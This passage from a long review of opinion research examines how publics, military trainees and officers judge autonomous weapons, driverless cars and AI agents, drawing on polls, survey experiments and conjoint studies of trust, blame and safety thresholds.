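- suggesting attack options during combat
- a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses above the three lethal ones on average. They rated the last use lowest, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In 2018, Ipsos had found Britons 54% opposed and 21% in favour. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a sharply divided public can produce an average near the middle, and people can call a use fairly appropriate without supporting it. The newer question also describes a defensive system, which Jungherr and colleagues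 expect people to accept more easily than an offensive one.

The six uses differ in more than lethality and autonomy. Finding an evacuation route helps people escape, and jamming a radio is a different task from reading a photograph. The study classes suggesting attack options as a use with a human in the loop and identifying targets as decision support, but in both cases the software only recommends. The sharp drop for the final item is therefore good evidence that people distinguish between advice on killing and killing without a human, but weaker evidence about how they view the levels of control in between.

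Jungherr and colleagues also found that support for the six uses together was by far most strongly associated with believing that AI benefits society (0.63 on a standardised scale where 0 means no association). Hawkishness, or readiness to see military force as necessary, had the next strongest association among the attitudes they had expected to matter. The moral view that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control had practically no association with support for the six uses together (−0.02). It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon taken alone (−0.17), but the association with belief in AI's benefits was still more than four times as strong.

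People who saw more risk in AI were, unexpectedly, slightly more likely to support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people fear AI because they think it is powerful, and so do not want their own army to be without it. This explanation would fit Gallup's finding about rivals, but a one-time survey cannot establish it. Still, people who worry about AI do not necessarily want armies to avoid it.

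### The public on driverless cars

Opinion about self-driving cars is better documented, because people can try them. AAA, the American federation of motor clubs, has asked drivers every year since 2016 whether they would trust a self-driving car or be afraid to ride in one.

| Year | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 75% | 4% | 19% |
| 2021 | 54% | about 32% | 14% |
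| 2022 | 55% | about 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The earliest row comes from Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), and the figures for 2021 and 2024 come from Kelley Blue Book. The shares of unsure drivers in 2021 and 2022 are 100% minus the shares who gave the other two answers.

Between 2017 and 2021, fear and trust both fell, fear by about 21 points, while the share of drivers who were undecided grew from 4% to about a third. An increase that large may come from a change in how AAA presented the answer choices, and until someone rules that out, it would be unwise to treat 2017 as the start of a trend.

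The rise in fear in 2023 is better supported. From 13 to 17 January, AAA surveyed a panel recruited to represent American households, and 949 of those interviewed qualified. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023) gives a margin of error of 4.3 points. Fear rose by 13 points from 2022, and if that year's survey was about as precise, chance alone could account for a difference of about six points. AAA's director of automotive research had not expected such a fall in trust, but linked it to high-profile crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on existing driver aids.

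The recovery since then is less certain. InsideEVs reported that of the 888 people AAA surveyed in 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% were trusting. Kelley Blue Book gives the margin of error as 4.4 points, so the five-point fall in fear since 2024 could be due to chance. The rise in trust from 9% to 13% is about at the limit of what chance could explain.

Some respondents may have been thinking of driver aids rather than driverless taxis. In the 2023 survey, 22% expected driver aids with names such as Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, and nearly one in ten drivers thought they could already buy a car that would drive while they slept. Someone who believes this and then reads about a crash involving a driver aid may conclude that self-driving cars are unsafe.

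A related survey shows that the fear depends on more than autonomy. Each year from 2019 to 2025, the AAA Foundation asked the same questions of licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell. All of these vehicles would drive themselves entirely, but a train runs on a track with few surprises, while a car has to cope with children, cyclists and roadworks. Drivers may therefore be reacting reasonably to the range of conditions each vehicle would meet. Their most common concern at every level of automation was malfunction. Over the same years, they came to prefer assistance that leaves the driver responsible for watching the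 road.

### People who have ridden in one

A university research centre surveyed 8,567 American adults about driverless cars in February and March 2026. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports that 7% of them had ridden in one and 24.7% would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding in one alone. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a similar question from 17 to 23 February, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, according to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026).

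Nearly all of the more than threefold difference in comfort between the two surveys comes from where the researchers drew the line. Pew's 7% excludes another 16% of respondents who said that they would be "somewhat" comfortable. Including them gives 23%, close to the other survey's 24.7%.

Both surveys found a large gap in comfort between people who had ridden in a driverless car and people who had not. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In Pew's data, 40% of riders and 5% of others would be extremely or very comfortable. These gaps don't prove that a ride removes the fear, but AAA's spokesman in Idaho, who was once a passenger himself, suggested in AAA's account of its 2025 survey that some fears may quickly subside with personal experience.

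The surveys cannot show how much of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders came from the ride itself, because people chose whether to take one. In Batur and Pendyala's data, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or a two-year degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Younger people, men and the well educated also tend to be more comfortable with the cars, and people who are terrified of driverless cars do not book them. Riders would therefore have been the more comfortable group even if the ride had changed nobody's mind. Asking the same people before and after a first ride would help, but a fair test would also have to assign the rides at random.

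Riders were also about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and to say they would rather cross the road in front of a driverless car than one with a human driver. But three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this just as much as everyone else. People seem to want a way out of a failure, however unlikely they think it is. If they wanted control only because the technology was unfamiliar, riders should want it less.

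### The same cars, different questions

British polls about driverless cars differ by 20 points or more, depending on what people are asked and who they are. On 29 January 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, and 62% said they should not, while 20% said they should. In June the Greater London Authority found that 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis in their city and 29% favoured them. This question was about taxis rather than all driverless cars, and opposing a service is milder than wanting the law to forbid it. Londoners may also differ from other Britons.

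In another YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% trusted driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all", and 59% said they would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. If price and convenience were the same, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver. This last figure doesn't necessarily show distrust, because someone who finds driverless taxis acceptable may still prefer to have a driver who can help with luggage.

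Attitudes also differ between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Americans seem to be warming slightly, at least to the idea. The share of American citizens who were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 (YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 2025) to 32% in May 2026 (YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 2026). Each sample had more than 1,100 people, so the rise is probably real. It is compatible with the falling comfort that the AAA Foundation measured up to 2025, because people can welcome the technology's development without being willing to get into the car.

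### Soldiers

Soldiers would have to fight beside autonomous weapons, and might judge them more by experience than by films. In early 2019 Galliott and Wyatt, of the University of New South Wales, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Almost all were aged 18 to 24, and none had yet commanded troops alongside such machines in a war. The researchers asked how willing the trainees would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described robots with four degrees of independence.

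Only 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled the robot's every function, and 6% were when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a predefined area, roughly as Brimstone does when it searches by radar, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing. Unwillingness rose sharply in the last version, in which the robot met common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

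In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9% of navy trainees, 48.2% of army trainees and 50% of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Weighted by group size, this comes to about 47%, which is less than the significant majority that Galliott and Wyatt conclude would refuse. It is still a lot of reluctance among people who had chosen a military career. Many of the other trainees were undecided, and a minority were in favour. The share who were fully willing fell only slightly between the last two versions, from 15.8% to 13.2%. The extra autonomy mostly put off trainees who had been somewhat willing or unsure.

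The trainees' concerns were more practical than those of the public. Asked about risks that would influence their willingness, over 86% rated accurate targeting and identification as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control, and 59.4% accountability. The trainees rated every risk on a scale, while Ipsos offered a list to opponents only, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the trainees ranked accuracy far above accountability, whereas the opponents in the Ipsos survey ranked accountability above technical failure. If the trainees' answers reflect their real reasons, better machines and tests would win over more soldiers than civilians.

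They also cared about whom the machine would protect. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as an important benefit, while fewer than 12% said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. Lower costs mattered to only 26.5%, although governments often cite them in favour of autonomy.

American evidence comes mostly from the US Army's own armaments centre, which designs weapons and so has an interest in knowing what soldiers will accept. Between December 2023 and September 2024 its researchers surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, some online and some after mock battles. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some wanted a person to supervise it or pull the trigger, and others would let AI identify, target and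 attack. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detection. They expected autonomous weapons to make units more effective, but did not regard them as teammates or as substitutes for human fighters.

The soldiers' standards depended on the form of the question. In written answers, some demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. In a separate questionnaire, which only 22 soldiers completed, they were asked how confident an AI system would have to report being before they acted, and the average answer was between 70% and 80%. Confidence differs from accuracy, because a system can be confident and wrong, but a system designed to meet the second standard would fall well short of the first. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the thresholds and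 say that future surveys should distinguish better between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons and use simpler questions.

Soldiers were more consistent about what they wanted to know before trusting a weapon. They asked how it distinguished friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and within what range it was safe. Decision-makers especially wanted to try the weapon themselves in varied and difficult conditions. After that, they most valued the word of soldiers who had done so, and they also wanted test results from disinterested outsiders.

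The armaments centre has also tried to measure trust directly, and found it difficult. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six events that ranged from a table-top wargame to live firing. Existing trust questionnaires seemed too general for battle, so the researchers wrote one that asked soldiers, among other things, to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire.

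They then ran a factor analysis, which checks which answers tend to rise and fall together. On a good measure of trust, the answers should form groups that make sense as parts of trust. Three of the four groups did: whether the device followed the plan and worked, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positively worded questions about trust that ran in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Many public polls report a figure for "trust" based on a single question, without any such check.

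Soldiers in the live-fire trials also saw the machines fail. One exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and a malfunction in the armed four-legged robot kept two of its six assigned soldiers from completing a round of practice. A soldier who reported low trust after such failures would be judging the machine he had just used rather than rejecting autonomy in principle.

### Managers and AI agents

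There seems to be little independent polling on whether managers would let AI agents act without approval. Companies that sell agents, or tools for monitoring them, have an interest in the answer. In *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) by GWI, which sells consumer survey data, 26% of people who had heard of AI agents said they were comfortable with agents taking an action on their behalf.

Asking whether people are comfortable with agents taking "an action" without approval is too vague for a workplace survey. The action could be putting a meeting in a calendar or emptying a bank account. A finance manager might let an agent match invoices to orders unsupervised overnight, but insist on approving every payment it proposes. She could truthfully answer either yes or no. Unlike a consumer, she would also have to consider her employer's money and her own job. A useful survey would specify the task,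 the most the agent could spend or delete, whether anyone could undo its actions, and who would take the blame. It would also ask separately what the company permits and what its staff do.

### Why stated attitudes do not predict use

In Lee and See's account, an attitude leads to behaviour only through an intention, and only if circumstances allow. The polls on driverless cars show mismatches between attitude and intention and between intention and behaviour, sometimes towards more use than expected and sometimes towards less.

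Some people use driverless cars even though they say they distrust them. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 28% of people who had been in a driverless car did not say they would feel comfortable riding alone in one. They may have ridden because they were curious, in a hurry or travelling with a friend who booked the car. People who had ridden in one wanted manual control as much as those who had not, although a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel. In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car but 53% said they would not choose a robotaxi, so at least some of those who were afraid had not ruled it out. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' overall impression of Waymo, the main American robotaxi company, got worse during 2026, while more of them said they would consider using it.

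Other people say they would use an autonomous system but don't. About a quarter of Americans would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but only 5% to 7% have ridden in one. Most have had no opportunity, since the services run in only a few cities. Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the gap, however, because use is also low in Los Angeles County, where a service runs. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 of the county's residents between February and May 2026, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service. Some residents live outside the service area, and many own a car and seldom take taxis of any kind, reasons that have little to do with trust.

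Stated distrust has even less bearing on whether weapons are used, because the people polled do not make that choice. A trainee officer can tell a researcher that he is unwilling to deploy beside a robot, but he will go where his commanders send him. Some of the stated unwillingness may also come from the word "robot". Twenty-seven of the Australian trainees objected to a robot even when a human controlled its every function. The same is true of the remote-controlled gun turrets on vehicles the Australian forces already use, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt the trainees would refuse to deploy with those. Soldiers under orders can still act on distrust in other ways. Galliott and Wyatt expect a unit that does not trust a machine to ignore it, minimise its role or leave it behind.

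Civilians can affect the use of weapons only through their governments, and many have not given the matter much thought. In February 2026, with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the news, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about it. A government would lose votes among the 79% who wanted a human to make the final decision only if they noticed what its weapons did and cared about it more than about prices or taxes. None of these polls measured whether they would.

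## Experiments that vary the description of the system

An armed robot differs from a soldier in many ways, so a poll that finds opposition to the robot cannot identify the cause. A survey experiment comes closer by randomly assigning respondents to groups that read descriptions identical in all but one detail. With enough respondents, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the altered detail caused the difference.

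Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, points out that survey experiments get round a common problem with polls. Nearly every question has some slant, but a slant that all the groups share cannot explain a difference between their answers. It can still raise or lower every group's answers together, so survey experiments are better at showing how much a detail matters than at counting supporters and opponents.

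### What a favourable scenario changes

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz tested whether Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons would persist if they read a good argument for the weapons. One group gave its opinion without any context. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would or would not work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. The public conscience has legal weight because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners for a ban cite polls as evidence of what those dictates are.

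Charli Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, objected that every scenario favoured the weapons. None described robots going haywire or slaughtering civilians, although respondents in her own 2013 survey had raised such fears unprompted. She also argued that conscience is what resists practical advantages, so offering people such advantages cannot measure it. She considered the group that read no scenario the best evidence in the study. In that group, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

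Horowitz replied that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already established that people were opposed. He added that if even favourable scenarios had moved nobody, that would have been striking evidence of deep opposition. This is a good defence of the design, and the result does show that for many people the objection is not absolute. But his respondents read only the advocates' case. In a real debate, opponents would describe the failures, so the experiment probably overstates how far advocates could shift opinion.

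Films may shape opinion before any such debate begins. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, since nobody can randomly assign people a lifetime of films. But the study also randomly assigned some respondents to answer questions about popular culture, as a reminder, before they gave their opinion of the weapons. Among the heaviest consumers of science fiction, the reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition.

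### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

A more effective weapon might hit the enemy more often or hit civilians less often. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how the risk of hitting civilians affects which weapon people prefer. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a drone that a pilot controls remotely, or one whose computer program decides what to hit. Respondents read different information about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then said which one they would prefer him to use.

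| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The study states the first percentage, and the other three are estimated from its odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who choose an option divided by the number who don't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds to 0.15, or 13%. A modest advantage for the machine then multiplied them by about ten, to 1.55, or 61%. The rise to 66% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

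Respondents had to pick one drone or the other, so someone with a faint preference for a human pilot counted the same as someone who would never accept the machine. Comparing the groups given different risks helps to tell these people apart. When the risks were equal, about 87% chose the pilot, but nearly half of all respondents seem to have preferred the pilot so weakly that a modest gain in safety outweighed it. About a third still chose the pilot when this put civilians at much greater risk. Some of them may object to any machine that decides to kill, while others may not have believed the figures.

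The rise from 7% to 13% also suggests that some people assume the machine is worse unless told otherwise. Rosendorf and colleagues checked this by asking another 300 Americans to estimate the risks themselves. On average, they put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Ipsos gave its respondents no error rates, so part of the opposition in its polls probably came from people assuming the weapon would be inaccurate. But participants in the Rosendorf study who thought the two drones about equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one, so expected errors do not explain all of the aversion.

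Responsibility had much less effect. Among people who read that the risks were equal, those who also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than those who did not. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought that legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same of moral responsibility, but neither belief predicted which drone they preferred. When respondents explained their choice in their own words, they rarely mentioned responsibility. In the Ipsos polls, by contrast, more than half of opponents selected lack of accountability as a concern from a list. Seeing a list may remind people of reasonable objections that did not decide their choice.

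This is not strong evidence that Sparrow's argument does not move the public. He denies that holding officers accountable would be just, and the questionnaire included only a sentence saying that they would be held accountable. A respondent who shared his doubt would have had no reason to choose a different drone after reading it.

The study measured concern for human dignity instead of varying it, because researchers cannot randomly assign a moral outlook. A month later, 836 of the original respondents said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether an autonomous execution machine in a prison would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many seem to have set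 the concern aside when it endangered fewer civilians.

"Dignity" may also be the wrong word for what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one, yet 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. Some respondents to the main experiment wrote that killing should be done by human hands, or that a person might feel compassion and hold fire. These objections are close to the philosophers', although hardly anyone used the word "dignity".

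Boko Haram is an unusually unsympathetic enemy, and all the respondents were American. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Mind over Metal*, 2026). They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The importance of error rates is therefore unlikely to be specific to Americans or to terrorist targets.

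### Nine features at once

Testing details one at a time takes many respondents if a dozen details might matter. A conjoint experiment varies them all together. Researchers describe each case by a list of features, draw the level of every feature at random, and ask each respondent to judge several cases. Because the draws are independent, the other features roughly balance out when researchers average the ratings of all the cases that share one level of a feature.

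In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used this method to ask 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied in weapon, civilian casualties and chance of success. Casualties influenced support most, but respondents often favoured a strike with cyber or conventional weapons over a more effective or less deadly one with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but it shows that the type of weapon can reduce support for a strike even when people know what the strike will do.

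Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested whether autonomy had a similar effect on American officers. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The services choose their generals and admirals from this group. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated their trust in nine randomly generated versions of the technology, on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

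The versions differed in nine features: where the system operated (ground, air or space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many friendly troops it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it. Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. The table gives the average rating of all versions with the same value for a given feature (he calls this a marginal mean) and its equivalent on the original five-point scale.

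| Feature of the system | Average trust, 0 to 1 | Same rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | .59 | 3.4 |
| Control shared between human and machine | .68 | 3.7 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | 3.4 |
| Maximum precision | .70 | 3.8 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | .47 | 2.9 |
| Fewest friendly troops saved | .58 | 3.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | 3.7 |
| American regulation | .66 | 3.6 |
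| International regulation | .67 | 3.7 |

The study's main coefficients measure the change in trust when one feature moves from a baseline level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other eight. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by .09. Lushenko describes such figures as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, so the figures are simpler to read as distances along the scale. A drop of .09 is about a third of a point on the five-point scale, and the largest coefficient, −.31 for the highest civilian toll, is a drop of about one and a quarter points.

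Officers' average rating of fully autonomous systems was still slightly on the trusting side of neutral, and the only average in the table below neutral was the one for the highest death toll. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, enough to offset the loss of trust from full autonomy if the two effects add.

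The level of autonomy affected trust more when the system was meant to kill. Full autonomy combined with a strike mission reduced trust by .12, while trust in systems with shared control rose when they gathered intelligence, relayed communications or protected troops. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". Others withheld full trust on principle. One wrote that he would never fully trust AI, however good it became, but accepted that it was a large part of the future.

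The size of a coefficient depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels, so these coefficients don't show that civilian deaths matter more than three times as much as autonomy. The baseline was two civilian deaths at most, and one officer commented on scenarios with one or two thousand. If the worst case had been ten deaths, the coefficient for deaths would almost certainly have been smaller. Officers knew each system's precision and death toll when they rated it, so the .09 coefficient for autonomy measures an aversion to full autonomy separate from any expectation of more deaths, at least among officers who took the stated numbers at face value.

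International regulation, which can serve as a form of assurance, raised trust by .09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasises that the regulation was international, but American regulation had almost the same effect, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Officers seem to have cared more about whether the system was regulated than about who regulated it. The general public may not care about either. In Kreps, George and Lushenko's *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023), a conjoint experiment on Americans, regulation made no difference to support, by Lushenko's account, while greater accuracy and less machine control increased it.

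Adoption by adversaries had no effect on the officers' trust, but Gallup's respondents were much more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other nations did so first. The two results are compatible, because a rival's purchase may be a reason to want a weapon but is not evidence that it works. One officer found adoption by China worrying, since the Chinese might have developed countermeasures too.

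The study has some weaknesses. The officers were a convenience sample, meaning people Lushenko could reach rather than a random selection, and he warns that they do not represent the American armed forces. Random mixing also produced odd scenarios, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. When officers rated the same scenario before and after the other nine, their answers agreed 87% of the time, which is good but leaves some noise. A larger difficulty is that two articles interpret the same survey differently. The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic deliberations, while the 2024 article presents them as evidence about machines on the battlefield. The battlefield reading fits the question better because the officers read about a new technology in the hands of army forces.

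In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes across the United States. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly if the systems contributed a great deal to the mission. These ratings had no consequences for the cadets, though, and experiments at West Point have since tested whether cadets follow a machine's advice.

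### Approving a system without trusting it

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same war colleges, in which officers were randomly divided into five groups. Each of four groups read about AI that made either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the whole war, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a description that mentioned neither the type of decision nor the oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

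Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3% lower. With human oversight of strategic decisions, trust fell by 10.5%. When AI made tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group and significantly higher than the officers' trust. Lushenko calls this use of AI "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs the humans.

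Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept a style of fighting they dislike because their services' plans depend on it. They may also expect machines to find and hit targets faster than the enemy can. Either motive would lead an officer to approve a system he thinks might fail, since the alternative could be losing to a faster enemy. However, the finding is a difference between average ratings, so it does not show how many officers approved a system they distrusted.

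Few officers are available for such studies, and splitting a hundred of them into five groups would leave only twenty per scenario, too few to detect any but large differences. The conjoint design works better with small samples because every officer rates many cases, but it does not make the sample more representative of the profession.

The experiment suggests that officers can approve of an autonomous system without trusting it, which complicates efforts to win acceptance for such systems. An armed force might wait longer than it needs to if it holds off until its officers trust a machine, but if it takes their approval as a sign of trust, it could find the machine switched off in the field.

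### Who gets the blame

A commander who expects more blame for a machine's accident than for a soldier's has a reason to refuse even a safer machine. That expectation has some basis, since Rosendorf and colleagues cite psychological research in which people tolerated errors by humans much more readily than errors by machines. But in experiments on who is to blame for a death, participants do not always blame a machine more than a human, or blame the people involved more when a machine is used.

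Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how a military system's work was divided between human and machine. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomous the machine was, so autonomy gives operators some protection from blame. This response is reasonable if the operator had less control, and it is what one would expect if the public, and not only philosophers, thinks there are responsibility gaps.

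In the same experiments, the division of work between human and machine had little effect on trust in the system's reliability. This seems to conflict with the earlier survey, in which Americans thought an autonomous drone much more likely than a piloted one to hit the wrong target. The results may differ because respondents to that survey considered both drones together, which encourages people to contrast them. Autonomy did reduce what Zwald and colleagues call interpersonal trust, so people may doubt a machine as a partner without thinking it less reliable.

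Cars provide a clearer test, because a human and a machine can share the driving and both make mistakes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver erred, respondents blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both erred, respondents blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automation.

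This means that if a human kept in the loop as a safeguard also fails to notice the danger, the public may direct its anger at that person, and the manufacturer may feel less pressure to repair the machine. The result does not carry over to driverless taxis, because they have no human driver to blame.

Neither experiment measures the blame that would fall on a general, minister or manager who decided to deploy the machine. These people have the most power to refuse a machine, and they could be right to fear blame even if operators have little to worry about. Lushenko predicts that leaders who followed a machine's advice into a failed war would face anything from censure to removal from office.

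### How safe a car must be

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of Americans about driverless cars that must choose between killing their passenger and killing several pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred not to ride in such a car themselves. In another survey, participants' stated likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 out of 100 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

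People would like others to buy the self-sacrificing car but would rather not buy it themselves. If regulators required it, fewer people might switch to driverless cars, and if those cars were much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, the rule could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The scenarios are artificial, however, because respondents knew for certain who would die, whereas a real car has to estimate what is in front of it and can usually brake. The finding is best read as evidence that people judge a machine differently when they consider what is good for the public than when they decide what to buy.

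Ordinary crashes are a more common worry than such dilemmas, and several studies have tried to measure how much safer than a human driver a self-driving car must be before people accept it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 respondents scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving vehicles and others the risk from human-driven ones. The researchers plotted how acceptance fell as risk rose and compared the risks at which the two kinds were equally acceptable. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for about one hundredth of the risk in current traffic.

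These demands can look irrational, since a car only slightly safer than the average driver would already save lives. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traces them partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Suppose a driver thinks she has half as many crashes as the average person. A car that has a third fewer crashes than average would seem to her more dangerous than driving herself, and she would want it to be at least twice as safe as the average driver before she switched. If most drivers think as she does, most will turn down a car that would make most of them safer. Across three studies with 4,566 participants, these biases proved hard to overcome.

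In the drone experiment, a modest safety advantage was enough to win over about half of the respondents, so the demand for a car several times safer than a human driver does not extend to all machines. Few civilians believe that they could fly an armed drone better than its pilot, and the respondents were not the villagers at risk. They also had to choose one of two drones, while Liu and colleagues' respondents judged a single kind of vehicle and could reject its risk without accepting another. The level of safety people require therefore depends partly on whether the question reminds them of the risk they would otherwise run.

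## Experiments that measure whether people follow the machine

Unlike the survey experiments, which recorded opinions about machines, reliance experiments record what people do with a machine's advice, so they can show whether people rely on it too little or too much.

The best-known result of this kind comes from forecasting experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes such aversion to a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes.

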